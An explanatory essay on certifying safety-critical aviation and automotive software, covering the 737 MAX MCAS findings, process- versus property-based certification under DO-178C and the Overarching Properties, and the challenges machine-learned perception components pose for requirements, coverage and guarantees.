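Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In each accident, a wrong reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the crew could not recover.

The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In October 2019 the panel reported that the certification documents sent to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was spread over many documents, and Boeing had not updated all of them when it changed the design. This made it difficult for the FAA to see how MCAS could affect the whole aircraft. An applicant can show compliance item by item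 and still leave a dangerous combination unexamined.

The panel also criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted activation. This assumption made the failure condition seem less severe than it was. A milder classification leads to less demanding requirements for everything that depends on it, including protection against a faulty sensor.

These findings concern assumptions and integration, not coding errors. MCAS behaved as its requirements specified. The argument implicit in DO-178C assumes that a separate safety process has supplied the right requirements, and in this case that assumption was false.

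Rushby and Daniels wrote before these crashes, so their statement about the safety record now needs qualification. The 737 MAX does not count against the record if "software failure" means only that a program departs from its requirements. But passengers have little reason to prefer that narrow definition, and the record no longer stands if the term also covers software that helps cause a crash by doing what its requirements specify.

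### The case for judging the product, and the reply

In a 2007 report, more than a decade before the 737 MAX crashes, the National Research Council called for certification to rest on more direct evidence about the product. It described the record of existing software certification schemes across many industries as mixed, with some largely ineffective and others counterproductive. The council thought developers of critical systems did more reviews, paperwork and testing than other developers, but used essentially the same methods.

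The National Research Council proposed that developers state what a system must be depended on to do and then present a "dependability case", an assurance argument that independent reviewers can examine. Developers could choose their own methods, as long as the case was convincing. As a rule of thumb, reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as constructing it. The council expected every case to include some process evidence, but it objected to relying on process and testing alone.

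Rushby and Reinhardt reached similar conclusions. Rushby thought certification might need to look more at requirements, specifications and code, and less at how people produced them, because outsourcing was eroding the industry's informal protections. In *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, Reinhardt (2013) reviewed Australian military aviation projects and found that weaknesses in current assurance methods had contributed to delays and left customers carrying risk. He designed a framework focused on how the product behaves and how its architecture prevents or tolerates faults, but could not evaluate it on an actual project.

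An explicit argument about the product can also be bad. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford favour product-focused certification, but they have also questioned safety cases. Rushby cites their work for the concern that such cases may not be trustworthy when parts of them are new. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. A standard at least draws on many people's experience, whereas a single applicant's argument may have had little outside scrutiny.

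Heimdahl and colleagues wrote the most direct reply to the National Research Council, in an FAA-sponsored study. They objected that the council had defined a dependable system as one that people can depend on, which is circular, and had combined safety with other qualities that can conflict with it. They also saw no data supporting the claim that formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify software, would reduce costs. In experiments by Leveson and her students, formal specifications led to more errors than less formal ones and were harder to read, even for graduate students trained in the mathematics.

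Heimdahl's team defended DO-178B mainly on its track record. They found that avionics software was expensive but relatively free from errors, and that none of the alternatives they reviewed was good enough to replace the standard. Most respondents to their survey also thought their company's assurance standard was effective. The National Research Council had suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the safety culture it encourages. Heimdahl's team thought instead that the standard reflects a culture the industry already had. If so, another industry could adopt the same process and get much less from it.

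The reply also objects that testing and formal methods mainly show that code agrees with its requirements, so they offer little protection when the requirements are wrong. This is a fair criticism of some of the National Research Council's recommendations, although the council also wanted people to judge dependability across the whole system, including its users and organisations, rather than by counting bugs in the code. The objection applies equally to most of what a software team does under DO-178C. Moving from process evidence to product evidence would not remove the problem if the product evidence still only compared a program with a requirements document. A property-based scheme also has to examine whether that document describes what the people who depend on the aircraft need.

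## How does property-based certification work?

In aviation, the most developed property-based scheme uses the three Overarching Properties: Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. Intent concerns whether the written requirements describe what people need, a question that is largely handled outside DO-178C. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) gives the text of all three properties and explains it. Holloway, the NASA engineer who reconstructed DO-178C's reasoning with Graydon, belonged to the working group that wrote the properties, but his document is not official FAA guidance.

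### The three properties

The statements themselves are short:

- Intent means that the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness means that the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

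The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that the stakeholders express. Stakeholders are people with an interest in what the product does and the authority to influence it. The desired behaviour must also include everything the safety assessment identifies and everything the regulations require, so a product whose requirements leave out an applicable regulation cannot have Intent. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of the desired behaviour, usually a set of requirements.

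The implementation is the hardware or software the applicant wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions are all known normal and abnormal conditions, inside and outside the system. The altitude alert in the earlier example would therefore have to behave correctly even when an altimeter signal drops out. Holloway warns against ignoring conditions because they seem improbable, and against trying to consider everything anyone could imagine. He thinks history shows that ignoring too much is the greater danger.

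An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. In that assessment, engineers identify and classify failure conditions, as the regulations define them, check the architecture against the resulting safety objectives, and look for threats and for single causes that could defeat several protections at once. They add any behaviour that safety requires and show that the finished product meets the objectives. Holloway says a product has failed when it does not do what people intended, even if the mistake was in how they recorded their intentions. His definition is broader than the definition of software failure that would exclude the 737 MAX.

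One reason for Innocuity is that manufacturers reuse existing components and may need only some of their functions, so a product can contain things that its record does not require. Innocuity also gives extra protection against derived requirements that the safety assessors never saw, such as the averaging of altimeter readings.

The working group avoided the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" in the statements because engineers in different fields already define them differently. People tend to rely on the meaning they know, even when a document gives another.

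### Having two properties without the third

The altitude alert shows how a program can lack one property and still have the others. Suppose the pilots said that crews need eight seconds to recover, but an engineer wrote five in the requirement. The program gives exactly five seconds' warning and contains nothing superfluous, so it has Correctness and Innocuity but lacks Intent.

If the engineer wrote eight seconds but the programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, the program would predict a climb during a descent and stay silent. The program would lack Correctness, but it would still have Intent because the record is right, and Innocuity because it has no extra parts.

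Finally, suppose the requirement and the calculation are right, but the team reused a communications module from an older product. The module also sends test messages over the aircraft's data network, and the autopilot processes them as altitude readings. The alert still sounds exactly when it should, so the product has Intent and Correctness but lacks Innocuity. If the record had prohibited such messages, sending them would be a failure of Correctness instead.

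### Requisites, assumptions and constraints

The statements and definitions fully determine what the properties mean. The rest of the text governs how an applicant may show that a product has them.

The requisites are six things that must exist before anyone can show that a product has the properties: the defined intended behaviour, a definition of the failure conditions, a record of the safety assessment, a record of the foreseeable operating conditions, DALs based on the failure conditions, and the implementation itself. Holloway explains that requiring the implementation prevents an applicant from making the whole case without using the actual product.

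The applicant must state two assumptions but need not justify them. One is that the stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour. The other is that the properties do not cover the work of performing the safety assessment.

These assumptions exclude a lot. Suppose nobody on the project realised that crews need eight seconds. The stakeholders would ask for five, five would be recorded, and on a literal reading the product would have Intent. The scheme deals with this case only by assuming it does not arise. Holloway justifies this on the grounds that aviation has long inferred competence from compliance with its guidelines, and that this has worked. If it stopped working, the group could turn the assumption into a constraint. The assumption about safety assessment matters just as much. Boeing's safety assessment included the belief that pilots would quickly counteract MCAS, and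 showing that a product has the three properties would not in itself require anyone to re-examine how the assessors had reached such a belief.

The eight constraints limit what counts as a legitimate demonstration.

| Constraint | What the applicant must do | Example for the altitude alert |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Define a process for ensuring possession, and follow it | Plans, and records showing that the team kept to them |
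| (b) | Match the means of showing Intent to the DAL | A deeper analysis of the warning time at level A than at level D |
| (c) | Set criteria for the evidence and show that it meets them, individually and collectively | A pass mark for each test, and a rule for when the tests are sufficient as a set |
| (d) | Keep all evidence under configuration management and change control | A test report that identifies the version tested |
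| (e) | Define how to show correctness between tiers of development, and do it | Checks of each set of requirements against the one above |
| (f) | Show correct operation in the integrated system or a representative environment | Tests on the aircraft's computer with realistic altimeter signals |
| (g) | Establish the data for making identical copies and keeping them airworthy | Instructions for loading and identifying the program |
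| (h) | Make the safety assessment address the whole implementation | An assessment that includes a bought-in operating system |

Constraint (e) needs explaining because correctness compares only the top tier, the defined intended behaviour, with the bottom tier, the implementation. The altitude alert has three tiers in between: high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. Nobody has a trustworthy way to compare the top directly with the bottom, except for unrealistically simple products. The applicant can instead check each tier against the one above, then explain why these four comparisons together show that the executable program behaves as defined in the record.

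The constraints were a compromise. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) reports that some members of the group wanted few or none, so that applicants and authorities could negotiate the terms for each product. Others wanted more, to keep the scheme closer to existing practice. Wasson and Holloway think some of the constraints are unnecessary and that (e) most needs to be changed or removed.

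### How the properties came about

Work on the Overarching Properties began at an invitation-only FAA workshop in December 2015, and the properties became public in September 2016. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) misprints the workshop's year as 2005. *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (Holloway, 2022) dates the workshop to 2015 and lists the reconstruction of DO-178C among the work that led to it.

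The participants wanted to generalise the existing assurance objectives for software, hardware and systems into a small set. They first called these "meta-objectives", but dropped the name because it encouraged people to think of them as objectives like those in DO-178C. After two more meetings in 2016, the FAA presented the properties at a public workshop in Texas. Reactions ranged from anger to enthusiasm, and enough were favourable for the work to continue.

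A working group then spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. It tried direct criteria, for examining the product itself, and indirect criteria, for examining whether the applicant's process would produce such a product. Case studies by the European project RESSAC found deficiencies in both. The group turned to explicit arguments instead. It finished the text of the properties in April 2019 and left the method of evaluation for a later document.

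### What process evidence is still for

Holloway explains the role of process evidence by imagining an oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that the three properties are enough for approval and that a particular product has them, an authority could approve the product without knowing who built it or how.

Nobody can be certain that a complex product has the properties. Holloway therefore expects authorities to keep needing insight into how developers work, at least until there are substantial breakthroughs in assurance. For example, a report that the altitude alert passed its tests is evidence of Correctness only if the testers followed the procedure and used the version that will fly. Process evidence can help show that a product has the properties, but it cannot show that the list of properties is complete.

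Constraint (a) requires a defined process but does not specify which one. An applicant may propose an existing standard such as DO-178C, and Holloway suggests this as an easy way to try the scheme for the first time. The team would do much of its usual work, but would also have to explain why that work shows the product has the properties. DO-178C would contribute most to Correctness, and the applicant would need evidence from elsewhere for much of Intent.

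Daw and Holloway accept two ways of showing Correctness. An applicant can show that the final product meets its specification, or can follow a process that systematically preserves correctness from one phase to the next. Property-based certification therefore differs less from process-based certification than the names suggest. An applicant who meets the objectives of DO-178C does not have to explain why they are sufficient, but under the Overarching Properties the same work would be a premise in an argument, and the authority could ask why it supports the conclusion.

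Using the properties would be optional. A company could keep using DO-178C, or use the properties for only some parts of a system. An applicant would not have to show that a product has the properties until it is ready for approval, but Holloway warns against leaving the evidence until then, because this would almost certainly delay completion and raise the cost.

### Showing possession with an argument

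Wasson and Holloway's guide explains how to write and assess arguments that a system possesses the properties. The smallest unit, an atomic argument, has one conclusion that the applicant wants the authority to believe, at least one premise that the authority probably believes already, and reasoning that explains why the premises support the conclusion. It may also contain bindings, which link terms to specific things in the world, and defeaters, statements that could stop a reader from believing the conclusion.

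The guide's argument for Innocuity has three premises. For the altitude alert, they would be that the team has identified every part of the program that the record does not require, that it knows their effects, and that those effects are acceptable. The reasoning is that these premises together satisfy the definition of Innocuity. A binding would specify which version of the program the argument is about. A possible defeater is that the compiler added instructions that nobody has examined.

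If the authority does not believe a premise, the applicant must support it with another atomic argument. The guide's main example is a subsystem that chooses manoeuvres for a drone to avoid collisions. To show Correctness, the applicant argues that the implementation agrees with the defined intended behaviour, and that the defined intended behaviour takes account of the foreseeable operating conditions. Agreement rests in turn on three premises:

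- The subsystem meets the criteria for success.
- Those criteria are acceptable.
- The methods of checking them are acceptable.

A verification plan and a verification report, which a qualified person inspects, support these. The report alone would show that the subsystem passed its tests, but not that they were the right tests.

Wasson and Holloway leave part of this example unfinished. The subsystem uses machine learning, so they suppose that the applicant relies on a new probabilistic verification method. The premises include the claims that this method has "property X" and "property Y", which are placeholders for properties that future research would have to supply. Writing out the argument identifies the missing evidence but does not produce it.

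An assessor examines the atomic arguments one at a time, asking four questions about each:

- Is it properly formed, with a binding for every term that needs one?
- Are the premises believable and relevant?
- Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge and the constraints?
- Does the argument justify as much confidence in its conclusion as the product requires?

A premise may be believable because people in the field accept it, documents or another argument support it, or all the parties have agreed to assume it. After examining each part, the assessor checks that every atomic argument succeeds, every chain ends in believable premises, and the whole satisfies the constraints.

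The guide includes exercises with faulty arguments. One takes its definition of Intent from an old, unpublished presentation instead of the current text. Another bases Correctness on tests in a simulator built for a different aircraft, which appears to violate constraint (f). A third includes the premise that the methods and criteria are acceptable but never identifies them. If the reasoning behind even one premise for Correctness breaks a constraint, the argument for Correctness loses its support, and so does the conclusion that the product has all three properties.

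Wasson and Holloway also warn about documents that only look like arguments. Some list dozens of premises under one conclusion and link each to a piece of evidence without giving any reasoning, which amounts to a checklist in diagram form. Wasson and Holloway add that, in their experience, people can no longer follow the reasoning in an argument made up of more than tens, or perhaps a few hundred, atomic arguments.

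The hardest question for the assessor is how much confidence is enough. Constraint (b) implies that a level A product needs a stronger argument than a level D product, but the guide does not specify how much stronger and leaves that to future case studies. DO-178C gives more guidance because it lists the objectives for each level.

### Three other lists

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also tried to state what software assurance should achieve without prescribing how, in its SW01 requirements for ground-based air traffic systems. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes a draft of SW01 and the reasons for it. To prevent falls from a cliff, a regulator can require a rail one metre high, or it can require only that people do not fall and let the owner decide how. The paper describes several problems with prescribing the rail.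 If someone falls anyway, people blame the regulation, although the owner is legally responsible for safety. Detailed rules also reflect best practice at the time they were written, and may eventually prevent people from adopting better methods.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, at the University of York, published a more general list, the "4+1" principles, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013). The principles are meant to apply to safety-related software in any industry. Under the first four, developers must define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down, satisfy the requirements, and identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour. The "+1" is that confidence that the first four have been met must be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

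European and American regulators started from existing standards instead. A joint task force set up in 2019 produced the "abstraction layer", published as EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards to ED-12C/DO-178C and ED-80/DO-254* (2023). For each process in the software and hardware standards, the task force asked what people do, what each activity should achieve and why. It turned the intended results into 20 criteria and the reasons into a rationale for each criterion. For example, the criterion for structural coverage is that requirement-based verification has exercised every element of the item, and the rationale is to prevent unexpected behaviour.

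| Concern | Overarching Properties | SW01 | York principles | Abstraction layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Intent | Requirements validity | Define safety requirements that address hazards | Specify requirements |
| Their meaning survives as developers add detail | Constraint (e) | Requirements traceability | Preserve intent | Specify requirements; control transformations |
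| The product meets them | Correctness | Requirements satisfaction | Satisfy the requirements | Realise and verify requirements |
| Nothing else does harm | Innocuity | Non-interference | Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour | Coordinate emerging functions; detect unintended ones |
| The evidence concerns the right version | Constraint (d) | Configuration consistency | Implicit | Configuration and change management |
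| Rigour matches risk | Constraint (b) | Five evidence levels in the 2001 draft | The "+1" principle | Safety levels A to D |
| Tools do not introduce or hide errors | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Tools |

The lists agree closely on the main concerns but organise them differently. The York principles have a separate principle for preserving meaning, whereas the Overarching Properties cover it in a constraint. The York principle on hazardous behaviour is also broader than Innocuity, because it covers the whole program and not just the parts that nobody required. Under the Overarching Properties, a hazard in a required part has to be identified through the safety assessment and recorded as a constraint.

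SW01 is the most specific about what a complete requirement contains. Penny and colleagues list function, timing, robustness, reliability, accuracy, use of computing resources and tolerance of overload, and the provider must justify omitting any of them. SW01 also makes the argument part of the objective, so a safe system would not comply unless the provider could show why it was safe. The draft distinguishes direct evidence, such as test results, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is trustworthy. At the higher evidence levels, the provider needs a second, independent argument.

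Of these lists, the abstraction layer covers the most practical detail, including planning, problem reporting, software that users can modify, and the transfer of a design to production. But most of its criteria begin by requiring that "a defined process ensures" some result, so it is a more general form of process-based certification. Unlike the other lists, it is meant for industry groups to assess whole standards from other fields, and the task force planned a trial on the car industry's ISO 26262. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) does not envisage authorities using it to certify individual products, because their assessments might be inconsistent.

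Deriving the criteria from existing standards has the advantage that those standards have a long record of use, but it also limits where the criteria apply. They assume the item has requirements that specify what it does, and they exclude machine learning, which the task force thought raised problems well beyond development assurance. The Overarching Properties do not exclude machine learning, but they have no comparable record of use.

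### What happened to SW01

The CAA put SW01 into force in December 2002. By the time the CAA published *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* in 2010, the final version had five objectives, with non-interference now separate from traceability. The guidance reports that everyone agreed the principles were sound, but that air traffic service providers did not know how to satisfy them.

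The CAA responded in 2010 with guidance that provides ready-made arguments for standard commercial equipment, such as modems and network routers. It covers equipment whose strictest safety requirement is no stricter than one dangerous event per 100,000 hours. Templates set out the claims and reasoning, and tables list the points given for different kinds of evidence. For the less demanding of two classes of equipment, a provider needs 100 points for evidence about failure rates and another 100 for evidence about function. The provider must choose this evidence from the options in the tables, unless it uses an entirely different method.

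The guidance also shows how specific a goal must be before anyone can test it. Providers had been writing requirements that limited the probability of "corruption" of radar data. The CAA told them to specify each kind of error separately, with limits. For example, errors of more than 2 but less than 10 nautical miles in aircraft positions may occur at most 6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The CAA also wrote guidance for providers who wanted to show that a change to their equipment needed no SW01 argument.

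SW01 was meant to let providers choose their own arguments and evidence, but many seem to have needed the regulator to supply both. For ordinary products, the regulator's templates added something very like a checklist to goal-based regulation. The objectives still applied, and a provider with unusual equipment could still make its own case.

### Are the properties too abstract?

The Overarching Properties are at least as general as SW01, so they are likely to cause the same difficulty. Delseny and colleagues wanted them refined before use. An engineer who reads that an implementation must be "correct" still has to decide which tests to run and when to stop.

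Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets one set of properties apply to technologies that no standard yet covers. They point to 14 case studies, which include ordinary avionics software, code-generating tools and neural networks, as evidence that people can use the properties in practice. They do not say that an authority approved any of these products on the basis of the properties, so the examples show that engineers can construct such arguments, but not that the arguments would win approval. (A later section examines some of these trials.)

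The Overarching Properties can also organise more specific qualities. Robustness, for example, is not an Overarching Property, and a product could be robust without doing what anyone needs. The applicant would state the required degree of robustness in the defined intended behaviour, which makes it part of Intent. As part of Correctness, the applicant would then use tests and analysis to show that the product achieves it, and argue why those methods are sufficient.

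Daw and Holloway accept part of the complaint. They say checklists work well for mature technologies, where industry and regulators agree on what an applicant must show. For a new technology there is no such agreement, so the applicant has to propose and justify both the detailed objectives and the activities for meeting them. The refinement that Delseny's group asked for is still needed, but it becomes part of each applicant's argument instead of part of a standard.

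Property-based certification suits a company with a novel product and experienced safety engineers. It is less attractive to a company with a conventional product, which can use DO-178C and benefit from decisions a committee has already made. It also shifts work to the authority, which has to judge a new argument each time. Wasson and Holloway advise companies to begin with small pilot projects, and say applicants and authorities would need training before they could use such arguments on real programmes.

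## Why is machine learning hard for both approaches?

The Overarching Properties are meant to suit technologies that no standard yet covers, such as machine learning. DO-178C assumes that programmers write code from requirements, which is not how a learned component is made. But learning from data also makes it harder to specify what properties the component should have and to show that it has them. A runway detector, which finds the corners of a runway in images from an onboard camera, illustrates both problems.

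### Requirements, data and weights

In the altitude alert, LLR-47 specified what to calculate, and a reviewer could compare that requirement with the line of code. A requirement for the runway detector might be to locate each corner to within a certain error, but no programmer could write code from that. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network, and training on labelled images sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The requirement influences which images the engineers collect, but it does not determine any weight.

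In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) explain that training data disrupt the usual tracing from requirements to tests because they replace a traditional design. Like Delseny and colleagues, they suggest that the data could count as detailed requirements. A system requirement to work in rain could then be traced to a requirement for rainy images, and from there to the images themselves. But the trace would end at training. Each weight depends on many images at once, so nobody can link it to the rainy ones or tell by reviewing it whether its value is right.

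*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also finds that DO-178C fails at this point, because the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights. The components considered here have frozen weights, so they normally give the same output for the same input, and a tester can repeat a test. The paper's claim that neural networks violate this assumption is therefore too strong for these components. But a tester cannot predict from the requirements what the network will do with an image nobody has tried.

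Machine-learned components are also harder to correct. The programmer fixed the altitude alert by changing one sign, and the team worked out which tests to repeat, but engineers would probably fix the detector by adding images and training it again. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can give a different result even with the same data, and that two models may behave alike but differ greatly inside. The team therefore cannot argue that a correction left the rest of the component unchanged, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

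Some kinds of machine learning keep more of the trace. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to the input, and Delseny and colleagues note that engineers can read a full set of low-level requirements from the trained tree. But neural networks are much better at images.

A learned component makes errors even when nobody has made a mistake in developing it. A software team can correct every error it finds on a known input, but a trained model usually gets some of its test images wrong. Suppose a detector's errors could cause a major failure condition, for which the limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the trained model errs once in a hundred hours. A more careful development process would hardly change the total error rate. Delseny and colleagues say such a system needs a separate protection that catches the model's errors. Existing standards are enough only if the model's own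 error rate is far below the acceptable risk.

### Structural coverage of a neural network

The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same operations: it multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them to the next layer. Delseny and colleagues report that almost every input image gives 100% code coverage, so a photograph of an empty car park would probably give the same coverage as one of a runway. Unexecuted code in the altitude alert pointed to a missing test or a missing requirement. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and code coverage gives almost no information about them.

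Researchers have proposed measures based on the network instead. One is neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the network's basic computing units) that the tests activate significantly. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes variants that distinguish a neuron's main range of activity from its boundary range, or that measure whole layers.

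Neuron coverage measures can help testers find unusual inputs, but they are a poor substitute for structural coverage as DO-178C uses it. If no test activates a neuron, the team cannot tell which requirement lacks a test, because nobody designed that neuron to implement a particular requirement. Activating every neuron would not be enough either, since the output depends on how neurons act in combination. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have more than a million combinations.

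### How much of the automotive standard still applies?

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It matches rigour to risk on a scale from A to D, with D the most demanding, which is the reverse of aviation's order. Its part on software lists specific methods, so researchers can check which ones still make sense for a learned component.

Salay and colleagues assessed whether 75 techniques apply to machine learning. Of these, 41 concern the software's architecture, which they assumed people would still design, and 34 concern individual units, which might be learned. About 40% of the 34 do not apply at all. For example, a rule against using a variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a trained model. Testing at the boundaries of the input range works unchanged, as does fault injection, in which testers deliberately damage the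 component, for instance by changing weights at random. Many of the most strongly recommended techniques also apply, but mostly at the lower risk levels.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods and looked more closely at verification (mainly reviews and analysis) and testing. They calculated what share of these methods would remain usable if a component had no specification, or if people could not interpret how it worked. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four risk levels.

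| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 50% | 52% |
| Has a specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |
| Neither | At most 26% | At most 52% |

The last row follows from the other two, because a component that lacks both cannot have more usable methods than one that lacks only one of them. A neural network for recognising pedestrians belongs in that row. The percentages depend on how strongly the standard recommends each method, so they do not show how many faults the unusable methods would have found.

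Salay and Czarnecki proposed replacing the complete specification with the strongest partial specification anyone can write and a set of requirements for the data. Reviewers would check that together these adequately cover the possible inputs. Developers could use machine learning only where a programmed component would be inadequate, and would have to justify choosing a model that is less interpretable than necessary.

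Newer guidance has adopted some of these ideas. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers and found that no certification method for such systems yet existed. The car industry has since gained ISO/PAS 8800, dated 2024 (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025). It includes checks on the quality of training and test data, and monitoring of the component in use. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving a component's safety requirements from sources that include its input space, a set of AI safety properties and weaknesses discovered in operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the models, while conventional software that prepares the data stays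 under ISO 26262, even inside an AI system.

Car makers therefore no longer have to adapt rules written for programmers to neural networks. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

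### The DEEL group's eight properties

Delseny and colleagues instead asked what properties a system based on machine learning should have to be certifiable. They also studied how development decisions could endanger safety by going through the decisions one by one, identifying the mistakes an engineer could make and working out the consequences. One of their examples is setting all the weights to zero before training, which prevents the neurons in a layer from learning different things.

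That mistake is easy to understand, but in general the group found it intractable to trace a design fault through training to its effect on safety, because training was too complex and opaque. The group therefore chose eight intermediate properties, such as robustness, and studied how decisions affect those instead of safety itself.

| Property | Meaning | A question the group left open |
|---|---|---|
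| Auditability | Independent people can examine how the team developed and verified the system | None listed separately |
| Data quality | The data are free of defects and have the desired features | How can anyone prove that the data represent the operational design domain? |
| Explainability | People can understand the model's behaviour | How much explanation does certification need? |
| Maintainability | Engineers can improve the system without violating the unchanged requirements | None listed separately |
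| Resilience | The system continues to operate after an error or fault | How can it detect inputs from outside its domain? |
| Robustness | The system copes with abnormal or unknown inputs, and responds alike to similar ones | How should anyone measure the similarity of two images? |
| Specifiability | A list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely | How can engineers identify behaviour that training has added? |
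| Verifiability | People can evaluate whether the system meets its requirements | When should testing stop? |

The group named seven main challenges. Six correspond to properties in the table: resilience, specifiability, data quality (including representativeness), explainability, robustness and verifiability. The seventh is probabilistic assessment, which means relating a model's error rate on a data set to the failure rates that safety engineers use.

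Delseny and colleagues consider these eight properties necessary but not sufficient, and accuracy shows why. They give accurate algorithms as an example of a certification objective, but accuracy is not one of the eight. Verifiability only means that people can check whether a detector meets its requirements, so a detector that fails to meet them can still be verifiable. Robustness is closer to accuracy, but it concerns abnormal or unknown inputs and consistent answers, and a detector that puts the runway ten metres too far left in every image could be very consistent.

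The group also did not set a minimum level for any property. It had given up tracing design decisions all the way to safety, so someone still has to argue that a component with enough of each property is safe.

### Specifying a pedestrian or a runway

Specifiability matters most for the Overarching Properties, because Intent requires a correct and complete record of what the product should do. Delseny and colleagues use pedestrians to show the difficulty. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. The requirement could say "person" instead, but the dictionary defines that word as "human", and so on without end. Human readers can use such definitions because they know what people look like, but a component that receives only pixels needs something more.

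Salay and Czarnecki show how much a partial specification can contribute. It could include a sufficient condition, for example that anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. It could also include a necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet tall. Neither condition settles the case of a person whose head is hidden behind a van. A third kind of rule states which changes must not affect the answer. If F is the classifier and g adds snow to an image, the rule for every image I is:

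F(g(I)) = F(I)

Engineers can use such rules to create training images, check the trained model or reject implausible outputs in operation. But some rules use words like "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

A stricter requirement can sometimes avoid the problem. Engineers can fully specify a requirement to detect every obstacle within 10 metres, and can meet it with ordinary programming and suitable sensors. Since pedestrians are obstacles, this is enough for a car that only has to avoid them, but not for one that has to choose which obstacle to hit when a collision is unavoidable.

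A runway is easier in one respect, because engineers can specify the right answer exactly. The runway's position and dimensions are known, so if engineers also know the camera's position and direction, they can calculate where the corners should appear in the image. But the difficulty Vidot and colleagues raised remains, because nobody can write down every way a runway may appear.

Delseny and colleagues conclude that the data set must be part of the specification and must be correct, complete and consistent. To show Intent, the applicant would then have to show that a set of perhaps millions of images leaves out nothing important. Innocuity also becomes harder to show. Engineers can find and examine an unneeded module, like the one that sent test messages to the autopilot, but a network may learn an unwanted behaviour that is spread over the same weights as the wanted ones.

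Recent work has made requirements for learned components more precise. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes FRET, a tool that translates requirements from restricted English into a logic that can express probabilities. One requirement in an industrial case study was that if a runway incursion occurs during an automatic take-off, the system must detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. The researchers and their industrial partner spent about 30 hours discussing whether the formal versions meant what the partner intended. Such care is justified, because another requirement in the study gives the probability as "greater than 0.99%", which, read literally, would allow the detector to miss 99 incursions out of 100.

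The formal version of a requirement treats "a runway incursion occurs" as either true or false. It specifies how often the system must be right, but does not define what an incursion looks like in a camera image. The probability of being right also depends on which incursions the system is likely to encounter.

### Statistical and logical guarantees

A statistical guarantee limits a component's average error rate over an assumed distribution of inputs, while a logical guarantee holds for every input in a stated region.

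As an example of a statistical guarantee, suppose testers draw 3,000 images at random from the conditions they expect in service, and the runway detector gets every one right. By the 3/t rule, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand.

This average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the detector always fails when low sun shines on fresh snow, which happens in one image out of 10,000. The chance that none of the 3,000 test images shows this is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The guarantee would still be true, because the overall error rate is only one in 10,000. But an aircraft approaching a snowy airport in low sun would get a wrong answer every time. The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions in service differ from those the testers assumed.

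For a logical guarantee, imagine a tiny network that receives only two brightness values, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It reports a runway if this score is positive:

score = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the score is 1.1. If each value can change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The first term is then at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the second is at most 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. The score cannot fall below 0.6, so the network reports a runway for every one of the infinitely many inputs in this region, regardless of how likely each one is.

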